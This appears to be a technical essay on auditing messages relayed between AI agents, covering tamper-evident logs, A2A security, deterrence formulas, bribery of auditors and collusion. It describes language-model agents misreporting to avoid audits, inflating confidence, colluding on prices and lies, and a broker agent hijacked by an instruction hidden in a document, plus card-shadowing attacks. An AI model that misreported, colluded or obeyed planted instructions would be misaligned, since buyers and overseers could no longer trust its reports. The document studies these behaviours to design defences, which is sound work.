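1. The sourcing agent logs that it is sending X at 100, and attaches a signed hash of its log to the message.
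2. The broker logs the message as received and returns a receipt, which contains a signed hash of the broker's own log.
3. The broker logs whatever it sends to the buyer and attaches another signed hash.
4. The buyer logs what it received and returns a receipt.

If the broker drops X, its log shows that it received X but never forwarded it. If the broker deletes the entry for X, the log no longer matches the hash the broker signed in step 2. The broker also can't invent an entry for an offer of 115, because a "received" entry needs a matching signature from the sender.

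The broker might keep two logs, one to show the sourcing agent and another, in which X never arrived, to show the buyer. To catch this, PeerReview assigns each node a group of other nodes as witnesses. Anyone who receives a signed hash from the broker passes it to the broker's witnesses, who then ask the broker for all log entries between the earliest and latest of these hashes. A broker with two logs can't produce a single log that matches all the hashes, and its signatures on them prove this.

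A node that fails to reply leaves no proof of misbehaviour, as in the backup service that Aiyer and colleagues built. In PeerReview, if the broker never sends a receipt for X, the witnesses pass the offer to it again and mark the broker as "suspected" until it replies. Other nodes can refuse to deal with it in the meantime. The broker must either acknowledge X, which commits it to having received X, or remain suspected. PeerReview marks a node as "exposed", a stronger label, only when it can prove that the node misbehaved, and it never exposes a node that followed the protocol.

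Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a shared email service in which three faulty nodes held the main copies of an item and claimed it didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, although the user who stored the item and the one who looked for it were never online at the same time. They also tested it on video streaming with 100 clients, one of which tried to avoid forwarding data. When that client forwarded data only after a challenge from its witnesses, it sent more traffic than if it had cooperated. When it refused to forward anything, the other clients cut it off.

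The guarantee holds only if every node is honest or has at least one honest witness. In a network of 1,000 nodes with up to 100 faulty, each node would need 100 witnesses to make this certain. Accepting a small risk greatly reduces that number. If each witness has a 10% chance of being faulty, five randomly chosen witnesses are all faulty about once in 100,000 times, so the chance that this happens to at least one of the 1,000 nodes is about 1%. This assumes witnesses fail independently, which is doubtful if they all use the same model to judge what they see. Even with five witnesses per node, average traffic in the email test rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

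PeerReview detects misbehaviour only after it has affected an honest node. Haeberlen and colleagues say this isn't enough where the harm is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money. PeerReview also can't check a node's reports about the outside world, so it would miss a faulty weather station that logs a light breeze as a gale, or a sourcing agent that logs a misread price.

### Why replay fails for a language model

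In PeerReview, the witnesses determine what a node should have done by running a trusted copy of its software, called the reference implementation, on the inputs recorded in its log. If the copy's outputs differ from the logged outputs, the node is faulty. This works only if the software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and it normally picks each one at random, weighted by probability. A witness that gives the same model the same two offers will therefore often get a differently worded summary, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the broker did anything wrong.

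Haeberlen and colleagues deal with ordinary randomness by recording the seed from which a program generates its random numbers, so that a witness can reproduce the same sequence. For a language model, the witness would also need the same model parameters, prompt and software, and companies that sell access to a model often keep its parameters private. Even with all of these, the arithmetic may differ slightly, because the hardware can add numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing. A rounding difference can change one token and then all the text after it. Operators can configure their systems to avoid this, usually with some loss of speed.

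Even if replay were exact, a broker that chose its own seeds could generate fifty summaries and record only the seed for the one that favoured Y most. The witness would reproduce that summary and find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the buyer could choose the seed after the broker has logged the offers.

The prompt poses a similar problem. If the broker's reference implementation includes an instruction to favour Y, replay will confirm that the broker followed it. Haeberlen and colleagues make this point about a shared storage service that lets users choose how much space to contribute. If the service allows users to contribute nothing, PeerReview can't expose those who do. The buyer and the broker therefore have to agree on the prompt in advance.

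Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that auditors could still use the logs without replay by checking them against a formal specification, where one exists. The specification could require the broker to forward every offer before it expires and to leave prices unchanged. A simple program can check both rules, regardless of how the broker's model words its messages.

For free-form summaries, witnesses can still compare an agent's errors with an honest error rate, as described earlier. If the agreed model leaves out the cheaper offer in 5% of runs and its mistakes are independent, the chance of three omissions in three deals is 1 in 8,000. Three omissions would therefore be good grounds for suspicion, but not the proof that PeerReview provides for deterministic software.

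Language models also make logs harder to share. PeerReview can substitute a hash for any part of a message that the node's software never examines, so a router's witnesses may need to see only the address. A model that summarises a document reads all of it, so its witnesses need the full text. Ko and colleagues point out that legal and privacy rules prevent companies from sharing their logs wholesale. Companies that can't share logs with one another would need a witness they all trust with the contents.

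### What A2A requires

More than 150 organisations supported A2A, a protocol for links between agents, by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Its security rules rely mostly on ordinary web practice. The table summarises the rules on encryption, identity and signing in version 1.0 of the specification.

| Measure | Status |
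|---|---|
| Encrypted connections in production | Required |
| The server authenticates every request | Required |
| The client checks the server's TLS certificate | Recommended |
| The server signs its Agent Card | Optional |
| The client verifies a signature before trusting a card | Recommended |

An Agent Card lists an agent's name, abilities and contact address. Signing the card helps guard against shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. But developers may not use signing even where it is supported. In AG2, a framework for building agents, they have to switch on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

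A valid card signature doesn't establish who the agent is, because the specification lets the signature include a web address where the client can fetch the public key. An attacker can sign a false card with a new key and include that key's address, and the signature will be valid. The client is safe only if it already knows which keys or addresses belong to organisations it trusts. The specification allows clients to keep such a list but doesn't require it. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, tells developers to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

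Card signatures don't protect the messages that agents exchange afterwards. Chen and colleagues noted that A2A defines no integrity fields for these messages. Two companies that want signed offers have to agree on their own format, for example through the protocol's extension mechanism.

The specification does address untrusted intermediaries for credentials, such as the access tokens that let an agent use a service. It warns that each agent in a chain can see any credential passed along it, and recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that asked for them. If they have to travel along the chain, it recommends encrypting them and making them usable only by that agent.

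The *Confidential Agent Messaging* draft would extend A2A to cover ordinary messages. It defines a signed envelope with an expiry date and a stated purpose, which agents exchange over end-to-end encrypted connections. The signed expiry date would limit replays, and the signature would give the buyer evidence of what the sender asserted. As of August 2026, the proposal was still an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months at most and should be cited only as work in progress.

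## Audit channels

A broker that signs a false price leaves evidence, but that evidence deters the broker only if someone checks it. An audit channel is a path outside the relay's control that lets someone compare what the relay received with what it delivered. Its designer has to decide who compares the messages, which ones they check, how often, and what happens after a mismatch.

### Where the channel sits

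In the broker example, the simplest audit channel is a phone call. After some deals, the buyer calls the seller of X, asks what price it quoted, and compares the answer with the price the broker reported. Each call takes time, so the buyer can't make one for every offer. The buyer has to ask about X, the offer it rejected, because the broker reported the price of Y correctly and checking that invoice would reveal nothing.

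In the drone experiment by Huang and colleagues, the coordinator sends the true cell values to Agent 1 but does not see what Agent 1 tells Agent 2. An audit channel would send a copy of Agent 1's message to a program that compares it with the coordinator's values. In the run described earlier, two of the four values Agent 1 sent were false in every round. Checking one value at random each round would have had a 50% chance of exposing a lie in any single round and a 94% chance of exposing at least one over four rounds.

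Checking only the cell that Agent 2 chose would have exposed a lie in every round, because Agent 1 made that cell look better than it was. The same check would miss the broker's lies, which make the rejected offer look worse than it was. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a relay has an incentive to overstate the chosen option or understate the rejected one.

After a mismatch, the buyer can fine the broker, stop using it, or correct the decision if there is still time. Publicity alone may also deter misconduct. In an experiment in *Colosseum* (2026), a language model read the private messages of agents instructed to collude and posted any sign of collusion where every agent could see it. Across 40 paired runs, this cut the colluding agents' average advantage from 3.8 points to 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 0.7 to 6.1 points.

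### When lying stops paying

When X is cheaper, the broker faces the same trade-off as Del Pozzo and colleagues' servers. If it gains V from an undetected lie and loses L from a detected one, lying doesn't pay once the chance of detection, p, satisfies

p ≥ V/(V + L).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions a real penalty with the same structure. In Virginia, a driver caught evading a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, evasion no longer saves money on average once the chance of detection reaches 5/105, or about 4.8%.

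At exactly the threshold, the broker does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that agents in this position do whatever is worst for the auditor, so a safe rate has to be slightly above the threshold. There may be no lowest safe rate, because the auditor can always choose a rate a little closer to the threshold.

An audit may also miss a lie. If the buyer audits a share q of deals and each audit detects a lie with probability s, the chance of detecting a lie is qs. Suppose sellers sometimes misremember what they quoted, so a phone call reveals a false price only 80% of the time. The buyer then has to audit 25% of deals to detect 20% of lies. If a call revealed only 15% of false prices, auditing every deal wouldn't be enough, and the buyer would have to raise the loss from 40 to about 57.

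Honest and dishonest reports may also cost different amounts to produce. If an honest report costs the broker h and a false one costs f, the condition becomes

p ≥ (V + h − f)/(V + L).

If the broker has to spend 3 on reading the offers carefully but only 1 on making something up, the threshold rises from 20% to 24%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a version of this condition with the two reporting costs swapped, which would set the threshold at 16%. That would make lies easier to deter when they cost less to tell, but the paper's own payoff equations lead to the formula above.

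Audits must also be worth their cost to the buyer. The dishonest broker described earlier cost the buyer 200 over a hundred deals, so if 25 calls stop all of its lies, they are worth making as long as each costs less than 8.

### Punishing honest relays

An audit that finds a false price doesn't show whether the broker lied. Suppose an honest broker misreports the price in 5% of deals by accident. With audits of 25% of deals and an 80% chance of detection, the buyer will punish it in

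0.25 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 1%

of deals. That sounds low, but the buyer has a 63% chance of punishing this broker at least once in a hundred deals.

A more forgiving buyer could wait for a second or third mismatch. The table compares the honest broker with one that lies in the twenty deals where X is cheaper. It ignores the second broker's accidental errors.

| The buyer punishes after | Chance of punishing the honest broker within 100 deals | Chance of punishing the dishonest broker within 100 deals |
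|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | 63% | 99% |
| Two mismatches | 26% | 93% |
| Three mismatches | 8% | 79% |

Waiting for a third mismatch protects most honest brokers, but a dishonest one that knows the rule can lie until it has two mismatches and then stop. On average, eight of its lies would go undetected before the second mismatch.

The right rule depends on the penalty. If the fine is 40 per mismatch, the honest broker expects to earn 800 in commissions over a hundred deals and pay 40 of it in fines. If the buyer instead drops brokers after one mismatch, it will probably lose an honest one within a hundred deals.

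Punishing accidental errors also weakens deterrence slightly, because an honest broker can still be fined. In this example, the buyer has to raise its audit rate from 25% to 26% to compensate.

More accurate relays reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* reports that a strong model had a recall of at least 97.3% after six relays. If an honest broker misreported 2.7% of prices, a buyer that dropped brokers after one mismatch would have a 42% chance of dropping that broker within a hundred deals. In every format except free-form prose, most of the loss occurred when the first agent wrote the message, so a relay that only forwards the message may lose much less.

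### Which reports to audit

An auditor who picks reports at random checks many that nobody had a reason to falsify. The auditor could instead decide what to check after seeing the reports.

Das and colleagues study an agency that pays people according to what they claim, such as a benefits office that requires applicants to have less than $2,000 in savings. The agency can fix an audit rate for each kind of claim in advance, or set the rates after seeing how many people made each claim. They show that waiting gives no advantage under certain assumptions, including that no single person's claim noticeably changes the overall pattern. This assumption may hold in a market with thousands of relays, but it doesn't for a buyer with three brokers who each supply a third of the reports.

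An agent can have a reason to lie when its own report determines how closely the auditor checks it. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of an input had influenced their answer. An auditor can test these ratings by replacing one part at a time and seeing how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the square of the difference between its rating and the test result.

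The auditor can't test everything, so it might concentrate on the parts the model reported as important. But each estimate comes from only three replacements, so it is often wrong. If a part really changes the answer half the time, three replacements can never give exactly one half, and even an honest report loses about 0.08 points on average. A model can avoid all the tests, and so lose nothing, by reporting 0 for every part.

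Zhang and colleagues calculated what a perfectly self-interested agent would do. The agent falsely reported 0 for 36.9% of the parts when higher reports led to more tests, but it was always truthful when the tests didn't depend on the report. Reserving 10% of the tests for parts chosen regardless of the report was enough to make about 98% of its reports truthful.

A buyer makes the same mistake if it checks only the prices that the broker reports. The broker can then avoid a check on X by leaving X out. The buyer would close this gap by choosing some deals at random and asking the sourcing agent for every offer.

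The 10% figure doesn't apply to the broker. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, hiding a part saves the model only a small expected loss, so a slight risk of a test outweighs it. But the broker earns 10 by hiding X. If the buyer audits 26% of deals and uses a tenth of those audits to check for missing offers, it checks for them in 2.6% of deals. Even if every check succeeded, the loss would have to be about 375 to deter the broker.

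A report-dependent audit can be safe when the report that avoids the audit earns the broker nothing. Suppose the buyer makes calls only when the broker reports that Y is cheaper. The broker can avoid a call by reporting that X is cheaper, but then it loses its commission. With an honest broker, the buyer makes a fifth fewer calls, because it doesn't check the twenty deals in which X is cheaper.

### Rare audits with large penalties

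The deterrence condition seems to let a buyer save money by auditing very rarely and imposing a huge penalty. With a loss of 990, a 1% chance of detection is enough to outweigh a gain of 10.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off for agents that report how confident they are in their own work. A coordinator selects the two most confident of six agents, so each has a reason to exaggerate. When the models were rewarded for being selected, they raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of those that could gain a place by exaggerating, 95.8% exaggerated enough to do so. Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced that share only to 51.6%. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so an agent just below the cutoff can gain a place with almost no penalty.

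Zhou and colleagues designed a mechanism that cancels the benefit of selection and charges agents for displacing others. It also scores randomly audited reports against the true outcome. If it audits only a tenth of reports, it multiplies the audited scores by ten, which leaves each agent's expected payoff unchanged. But at that rate, the variance of payoffs was 15 times as high as with full audits in one set of tasks and 30 times as high in another. The mechanism audited nobody in more than half of the rounds.

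This matters to a small company that can't pay a fine of 990 for an accidental error, though not to an agent that cares only about its average payoff, as the theory assumes. Such a company also has less to lose than the formula assumes, so the threat of a fine deters it less.

The mechanism also requires a figure for what an agent gains from selection. When Zhou and colleagues introduced a 5% error in that figure, the coordinator made the intended selection only 46.5% of the time. They warn that the guarantee doesn't cover benefits the platform can't see, such as a secret commission from the seller of Y.

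### Exclusion as the only penalty

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies an organisation that repeatedly gives a resource, such as computing time, to whichever agent reports the highest value for it. If an audit shows that the winner exaggerated, the organisation can't fine the agent or take the resource back, but it can ignore that agent's reports from then on.

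The threat works only on agents that expect to earn enough from future deals. An honest broker earns an average commission of 8 per deal. Suppose it keeps the 10 it gains from a lie even if the buyer later detects the lie. With five deals left after this one, it would risk losing 40, so a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. With two deals left, the chance must be 62.5%. With one left, the broker would lose only 8, which is less than it gains by lying, so no audit rate deters it.

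Dai and colleagues therefore raise the audit rate as an agent's expected future winnings shrink. The table applies their formula to three equally matched agents, assuming that winners always value the resource at half the maximum or more.

| Rounds | Audits at a fixed rate of 10% | Audits at the adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | About 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | About 2,200 |

Adaptive auditing takes slightly more audits in the shorter game but far fewer in the longer one. It also lowers the limit on the total value lost through misallocation from 60 to 9 times the maximum value of one round's resource.

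The guarantee for adaptive audits is weaker. Dai and colleagues prove only that an equilibrium with these advantages exists, whereas the limit for fixed audits holds in every equilibrium. The adaptive rate also depends on an estimate of how often each agent will win, which agents may try to distort. To counter this, the mechanism lets all agents flag a biased estimate and gives them an incentive to do so.

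### A test with a trader and a risk manager

Bańka and Chudziak tested audits on two GPT-4.1 agents. One agent, the trader, proposes a financial position and knows whether it meets the firm's risk limits. The other, the risk manager, decides whether to approve it. In one version, the risk manager sees only the proposal. In the other, the trader adds a short explanation and fills in fixed fields, such as whether the position is a hedge and whether the risk is within the limit. The risk manager audits some of these claims against the true values.

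With the fixed fields, the risk manager approved more than 96% of proposals that were just within the limit, even when it audited nothing, compared with at most about 9% without them.

Bańka and Chudziak also varied the trader's incentives while auditing 30% of proposals. The third column below applies the deterrence condition, assuming equal reporting costs.

| Trader's gain from approval | Trader's loss if an audit fails | Detection needed to deter lying | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
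|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0% |

The paper interprets the low rates of bad approvals as evidence that audits deter lies. But a 30% audit rate can't produce the 67% chance of detection needed to deter lying, so a trader that followed its payoffs should have lied freely in the second case. The model may have been honest for other reasons, or may not have worked out that lying had the higher payoff.

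When each audit checked only one claim, no audit failed, yet bad approvals stayed low, at 0.6%, compared with 1% when audits checked all four claims. Either the threat of an audit or the trader's training might have kept it honest. Running the high-temptation case at several audit rates, including zero, would help separate the two explanations.

### Which channels to audit

A system with many agents has many channels, and checking all of them may cost too much. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, rank channels by how much damage a false message on each could do. The ranking needs no data from attacks:

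1. Six measures come from a map of the network, such as how many of the shortest routes between agents use the channel and whether messages could take another route.
2. Two more come from trial runs on ordinary tasks. One removes the channel and the other replaces its messages with empty filler, and each records how far accuracy falls.
3. The method ranks the channels on every measure and averages the ranks.

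Li and colleagues then put false information into one channel at a time and counted how often a correct result became wrong. In a simulated customer service department where each agent held different information, the top tenth of channels in the ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks. Choosing channels at random would have covered 15.5%, and perfect hindsight 39.6%. Ranking channels by the map alone covered only 16.9%, so most of the benefit came from the trial runs.

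An auditor can still miss the false message when checking the right channel. Automatic detectors on a fifth of the channels prevented 32.2% of attacks when placed using the ranking, compared with 14% when placed at random.

The ranking matters less when agents can check each other's information. Attacks succeeded much less often in a debate where every agent saw the original question, so there was less to gain from choosing channels carefully. The tests used fairly small open-weight models, but the advantage of protecting agents that hold unique information should apply more widely.

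An attacker can use the ranking too. When Li and colleagues attacked two channels at once, 48% of attacks on the top-ranked channels succeeded, compared with 35% on randomly chosen ones. A self-interested relay could learn which channels nobody checks, so auditors should still check some of the lower-ranked channels at random. The ranking also doesn't account for motive, so a channel with a modest ranking may be worth auditing if the relay on it earns a commission.

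### Relays that audits can only find

Fines may not deter a relay that can behave arbitrarily, because it doesn't weigh gains against losses. For example, if an instruction hidden in a document has taken over the broker's agent, the agent may keep lying however large the fine. Audits can still catch it. If each lie has a 20% chance of being detected and leads the buyer to overpay by 10, the buyer will catch the agent after five lies on average, having overpaid by 50. Auditing more often reduces this loss, but raising the fine doesn't. If one bad decision could be disastrous, the audit has to happen before the recipient acts.

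Some messages are hard to audit. A seller may not remember an expired price, and nobody can say exactly which facts a summary should have kept. If an auditor wrongly objects to 5% of faithful summaries and the audit rate is 25%, honest relays would be penalized in 1.25% of deals even if they never made a mistake. Bańka and Chudziak avoid this problem by assuming that every audit reveals the truth.

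Comparing what a relay received with what it delivered also can't reveal the source's errors or reliably expose influence that leaves no trace in the text, as in the study of recall campaigns.

### The auditor's interests

If audits deter all lies, the auditor never finds anything and may stop looking. Once the broker notices that the auditor has stopped, it can start lying again. The buyer can guard against this by occasionally planting a false price that the auditor should find. Reynouard and colleagues' protocol similarly uses deliberate errors to keep verifiers honest.

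The broker might also bribe the auditor. It gains 10 from a hidden lie and loses 40 from a reported one, so it would pay up to 50 to stop the auditor from reporting a mismatch. If the loss rises to 90, it would pay up to 100. Heavier penalties therefore deter lying only if the auditor is hard to corrupt.

*SolidWall*, an anonymous manuscript, proposes drawing a small committee of auditors at random from the other agents, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. If 5 of 20 agents are dishonest, they have about a 7% chance of holding a majority on a committee of five and a 0.8% chance on a committee of nine. The calculation assumes that the honest agents judge correctly, but agents that run on the same model may all miss the same lie, and honest auditors may later join the relays they check.

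### What an AI agent can lose

The deterrence condition assumes that whoever decides whether to lie bears the loss L. But the company that operates the agent pays the fine, so the fine changes the agent's behaviour only if something links the company's loss to the agent's decisions.

One way to connect an audit penalty to an agent's behavior is for the operator to state in the prompt what the agent would gain by lying and what it would lose if caught. Zhang and colleagues tested this on five commercial models. When given a table of the expected payoff for each possible report, the models almost always chose the most profitable one, whether or not it was truthful. When given only a description of the audit rule, they had to work out the payoffs themselves and chose the truthful report much less often, even under the rule that rewarded it. An agent may therefore fail to respond to a penalty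 because the prompt doesn't explain how the penalty affects its payoffs.

A model that responds to numbers in a table may just be following an instruction to maximise a score, not experiencing a loss. This matters in practice because a dishonest operator can leave the buyer's fine out of the prompt. The buyer might tell the broker's agent about the fine directly, but the agent could treat this as one more claim in a message.

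A fine can still work by influencing the operator, which can change the prompt, switch to another model or check messages before they are sent. The condition p ≥ V/(V + L) then describes the operator's decision about what kind of agent to run, rather than the agent's decision about a particular lie. The effect is slower, since the operator may not respond until it has received several fines. But fines can also reduce accidental errors, because they give the operator a reason to test its agent more carefully.

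Exclusion is just as ambiguous, because the buyer could exclude either the agent or its operator. An agent that exists for one task and then shuts down has no future deals to lose. If the buyer excludes only that agent, the operator can start another with the same model and prompt. Excluding the operator is a more credible threat, provided the operator can't return under a new name.

Developers could apply the penalty to the model itself during training by lowering its reward when audits find false reports, which may make such reports less likely. When the model later runs as a broker's agent, this effect would depend on whether the honesty learned in training carries over to a new setting with a real commission, not on the threat of a penalty.

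A designer can adapt the earlier test of the broker's agent by varying the chance of detection instead of the commission. If the agent gains 10 from an undetected lie and loses 40 from a detected one, false prices should become much rarer as the chance of detection passes 20%. If it loses 90, the drop should come at 10%. If the number of false prices doesn't change, the buyer has to penalise the operator instead or use defences that don't depend on the agent's motives, such as signed offers.

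## When relays act together

The deterrence condition for a single relay compares what the relay gains by lying with what it risks. A coalition, a group of agents that choose their deviations jointly for shared gain, can profit from a lie that no member would tell alone. A system can therefore be safe against every lone relay and still fail when two cooperate.

### Two brokers who split a commission

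Suppose the buyer again accepts any price that two of its three brokers report and drops the one that disagrees. Only the first broker earns the commission of 10 on Y. If it lies alone, it gains nothing and loses the buyer's business.

The first broker can instead offer the second broker 5 to join it in reporting X at 115 rather than 100. The two then outvote the third, and the buyer takes Y.

To outvote a coalition of c brokers, the buyer needs 2c + 1 brokers and a quorum of c + 1, the same numbers as for c arbitrary relays. If two brokers collude, the buyer therefore needs five brokers and a quorum of three. The first broker could still recruit a third member to the coalition, but each member's share of the commission would fall to 3.33.

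The deterrence condition changes too. Comparing the brokers' reports used to expose every lone lie, but it reveals nothing once two brokers agree on a figure, so the buyer has to rely on audits. If an audit exposes the lie with probability p, and each of the c liars then loses L, the coalition gains nothing by lying when

p ≥ V/(V + cL),

where V is the commission they share. With a commission of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 20% for one broker and about 11% for two. The pair is easier to deter because one phone call to the seller of X exposes both of them. If the buyer punishes only one of the two, the threshold goes back up to 20%. The same happens if the seller of Y pays each broker a full commission of 10.

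### (k,t)-robustness

A Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by one agent at a time. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a stronger standard, (k,t)-robustness, in which k agents may deviate together for gain while t others do anything at all. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, define it by two requirements:

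- Nothing that t agents do can leave the others worse off.
- No group of up to k agents can deviate in a way that benefits all its members, even if the t arbitrary agents help and they all share their private information.

A (1,0)-robust equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium. A stronger version of the second requirement allows no member of the group to benefit. This covers groups in which one agent hijacks, threatens or pays the rest. If the brokers' payoffs exclude the side payment of 5, only the first broker gains from the false price, so only the stronger version rules out the lie.

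The definition assumes that coalition members can talk to each other, and this communication can destroy an equilibrium. In one of Abraham and colleagues' games, a player earns 1 by passing, 5 by correctly guessing another player's secret bit, and −5 by guessing wrongly. A blind guess earns 0 on average, so the player passes. If the other player reveals the bit, guessing always earns 5. A threat model for relays therefore has to state whether they can message each other, as well as what they can send to the recipient.

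Abraham and colleagues used this standard to ask when agents can do without a trusted mediator, which collects everyone's private information and tells each agent what to do. If there are enough agents, they can get the same result by messaging each other directly. The number needed depends on what else is available.

| Number of agents, n | Other conditions | Result | Smallest group for k = 2 and t = 1 |
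|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | None | Exact | 10 |
| More than 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a way to punish | Exact | 8 |
| More than 2k + 2t | Broadcast | Approximate | 7 |
| More than k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate | 6 |
| More than k + t | Cryptography and trusted public keys | Approximate | 4 |

In an approximate result, a deviating agent may gain a small amount, which the designer can make as small as desired. The remaining agents have a way to punish if they can make everyone worse off than in the equilibrium. Broadcast means that a message reaches everyone in the same form. Below each threshold, some games have no solution under those conditions, though others may.

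In the second and fourth rows, a self-interested agent raises the required number by less than an arbitrary agent does. The proof for the second row treats the self-interested agent as an arbitrary agent that is deterred by the risk of detection.

Many games have no equilibrium that resists coalitions. Reynouard and colleagues give the example of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only outcome in which neither would gain by changing their choice alone. But both would gain if they changed together.

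### Paying a member to betray the others

A buyer can use this dilemma against a coalition. In the broker example, the second broker earns 5 by going along with the false price. If the buyer offers more than 5 for proof of the plan, such as a signed offer to split the commission, the second broker earns more by reporting it. The buyer can fund the reward by fining the first broker 40. The reward shouldn't exceed the fine, or the two brokers could stage a fraud, report it and share the profit.

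Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021), in *TRAP*, built a consensus protocol for blockchains on this idea. The coalition they worry about makes honest participants accept conflicting versions of the ledger, so that its members can spend the same money twice. The protocol works as follows:

1. Every participant pays a deposit.
2. The participants reach a provisional decision by exchanging signed messages. To split the honest participants, a coalition has to sign contradictory messages, which prove the fraud.
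3. Before the decision becomes final, a coalition member can submit this proof in encrypted form. It has to do so before it learns whether enough others have done the same to defeat the plan.
4. The protocol picks one of these members at random to receive the reward. The other exposed members lose their deposits.

With k self-interested and t arbitrary participants, the protocol works if

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

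Seven participants can therefore tolerate two that are self-interested and one that behaves arbitrarily, whereas the classical limit allows only two faulty participants in total. The paper's example has seven generals, one of them bribed and two behaving arbitrarily. Seven is just short of the bound for that case, which is 3/2 + 6 = 7.5, so it would take eight generals.

The bound depends on Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's assumption that a coalition gains at most a known amount G, which its self-interested members split equally. The deposit and the reward are proportional to G. For the group of seven with two self-interested members, each deposit must be more than a quarter of G, and the reward is twice the deposit. If G is 100, a deposit of 26 gives a reward of 52, which is more than a member's share of 50. But if an outsider secretly raises the gain to 200, each share is 100 and betrayal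 no longer pays.

The same researchers later derived a bound that doesn't depend on gains. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2023), in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities*, classify participants by the kind of fault they commit. Besides t arbitrary participants, d "deceitful" ones send conflicting messages, and q "benign" ones only hold up the decision, for example by crashing. Consensus is possible exactly when

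n > 3t + d + 2q.

Seven participants can then tolerate one arbitrary and three deceitful members, because the protocol excludes anyone whose signatures prove a contradiction.

Both protocols depend on colluders contradicting themselves, but the two brokers report 115 to everyone, so their signatures are consistent with each other. The buyer can prove the lie only with other evidence, such as the sourcing agent's signed offer of 100.

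### Passing data from one group to another

Vilaça, Denysyuk and Rodrigues (2012), in *Asynchrony and Collusion in the N-party BAR Transfer Problem*, study a task closer to relaying. In volunteer computing, one group of machines, the producers, may need to send its results to another group, the consumers. The producers should all hold the same result, and every honest consumer must receive it. Some members of either group may behave arbitrarily, and self-interested ones may collude within or across the groups.

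Their solution avoids sending the full result from every producer to every consumer:

1. Each producer splits the result into coded blocks, such that any B of them are enough to rebuild it. It computes a hash of every block and signs the list.
2. It sends the signed list to all consumers and its own block to some of them.
3. A consumer trusts a list once more producers have signed it than could be arbitrary. It then rebuilds the result from B blocks that match the list.
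4. Each consumer reports the signatures it received to a trusted observer, which rewards those who did their part.

Without collusion, a system needs at least three producers and two consumers to tolerate one arbitrary member in each group. If up to three producers and two consumers may also collude, it needs at least five producers and four consumers. In general, the total number of producers must be more than twice the number of arbitrary producers, and also more than the number of arbitrary and colluding producers combined. The total number of consumers must be more than the number of arbitrary and colluding consumers combined.

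The observer pays nobody unless enough producers and consumers have confirmed each other's work. As in the BAR model, self-interested agents expect the worst from agents that behave arbitrarily. A coalition that skips part of its work must therefore assume that there will be too few confirmations and that none of its members will be paid.

Sending messages lowers a participant's utility in this model, and earlier work had shown that (k,t)-robustness is then impossible when both k and t are above zero. Vilaça and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, which lets members of a coalition deviate among themselves as long as outsiders observe the same behaviour. For example, a producer may sign hashes that a partner computed, without doing the calculation itself. This is harmless if every correct calculation gives the same result. But if two language model relays share one summary, the recipient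 may treat it as two independent reports and count a single mistake twice.

### A broker who pays the auditor

The transfer scheme also relies on an honest observer. Suppose the broker's auditor will instead hide a lie for a bribe of b. The broker keeps its gain V and pays the bribe only when the auditor finds the lie, so lying stops paying when

p ≥ V/b.

The condition no longer depends on the loss L, which now only helps set the largest bribe the broker would pay (50 in the earlier example). With a bribe of 20, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 50%. If the auditor accepts a bribe of less than 10, the broker profits from lying even if the auditor finds every lie.

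The buyer can make the auditor more expensive to bribe by giving it the fine of 40 whenever it proves that a broker lied. The auditor then has no reason to accept less than 40, which lowers the threshold to 25%. The reward should require signed evidence, because otherwise the auditor could earn it by accusing honest brokers.

A second auditor helps more. If both check the same deals and the first to prove a lie gets the whole 40, each will demand at least 40 to stay silent. Hiding a lie would then cost the broker 80, more than the 50 at stake, so the threshold returns to 20%. This assumes the auditors don't form their own coalition and agree to a lower price.

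Bribery also affects the quorum. If the buyer accepts a price whenever two of three reports agree, and the broker and the auditor each supply one report, a single bribe can produce the two matching reports. The buyer has to count the broker and the auditor as two colluding reporters, so it again needs five reports and a quorum of three.

### Sellers that raise their prices

Huang and colleagues tested whether language model agents would keep prices high without instructions to collude. Three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 per unit. In each of ten rounds, they simultaneously posted a price and a short message that the other sellers could read. The cheapest seller won the sale, and sellers who tied shared it. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own total profit, so under ordinary competition they should have undercut each other until the price was close to 10.

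Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or the winning price stayed at 15 or more. They ran each of three prompts five times.

| Prompt | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Rules and profit goal only | 1 of 5 |
| Added advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
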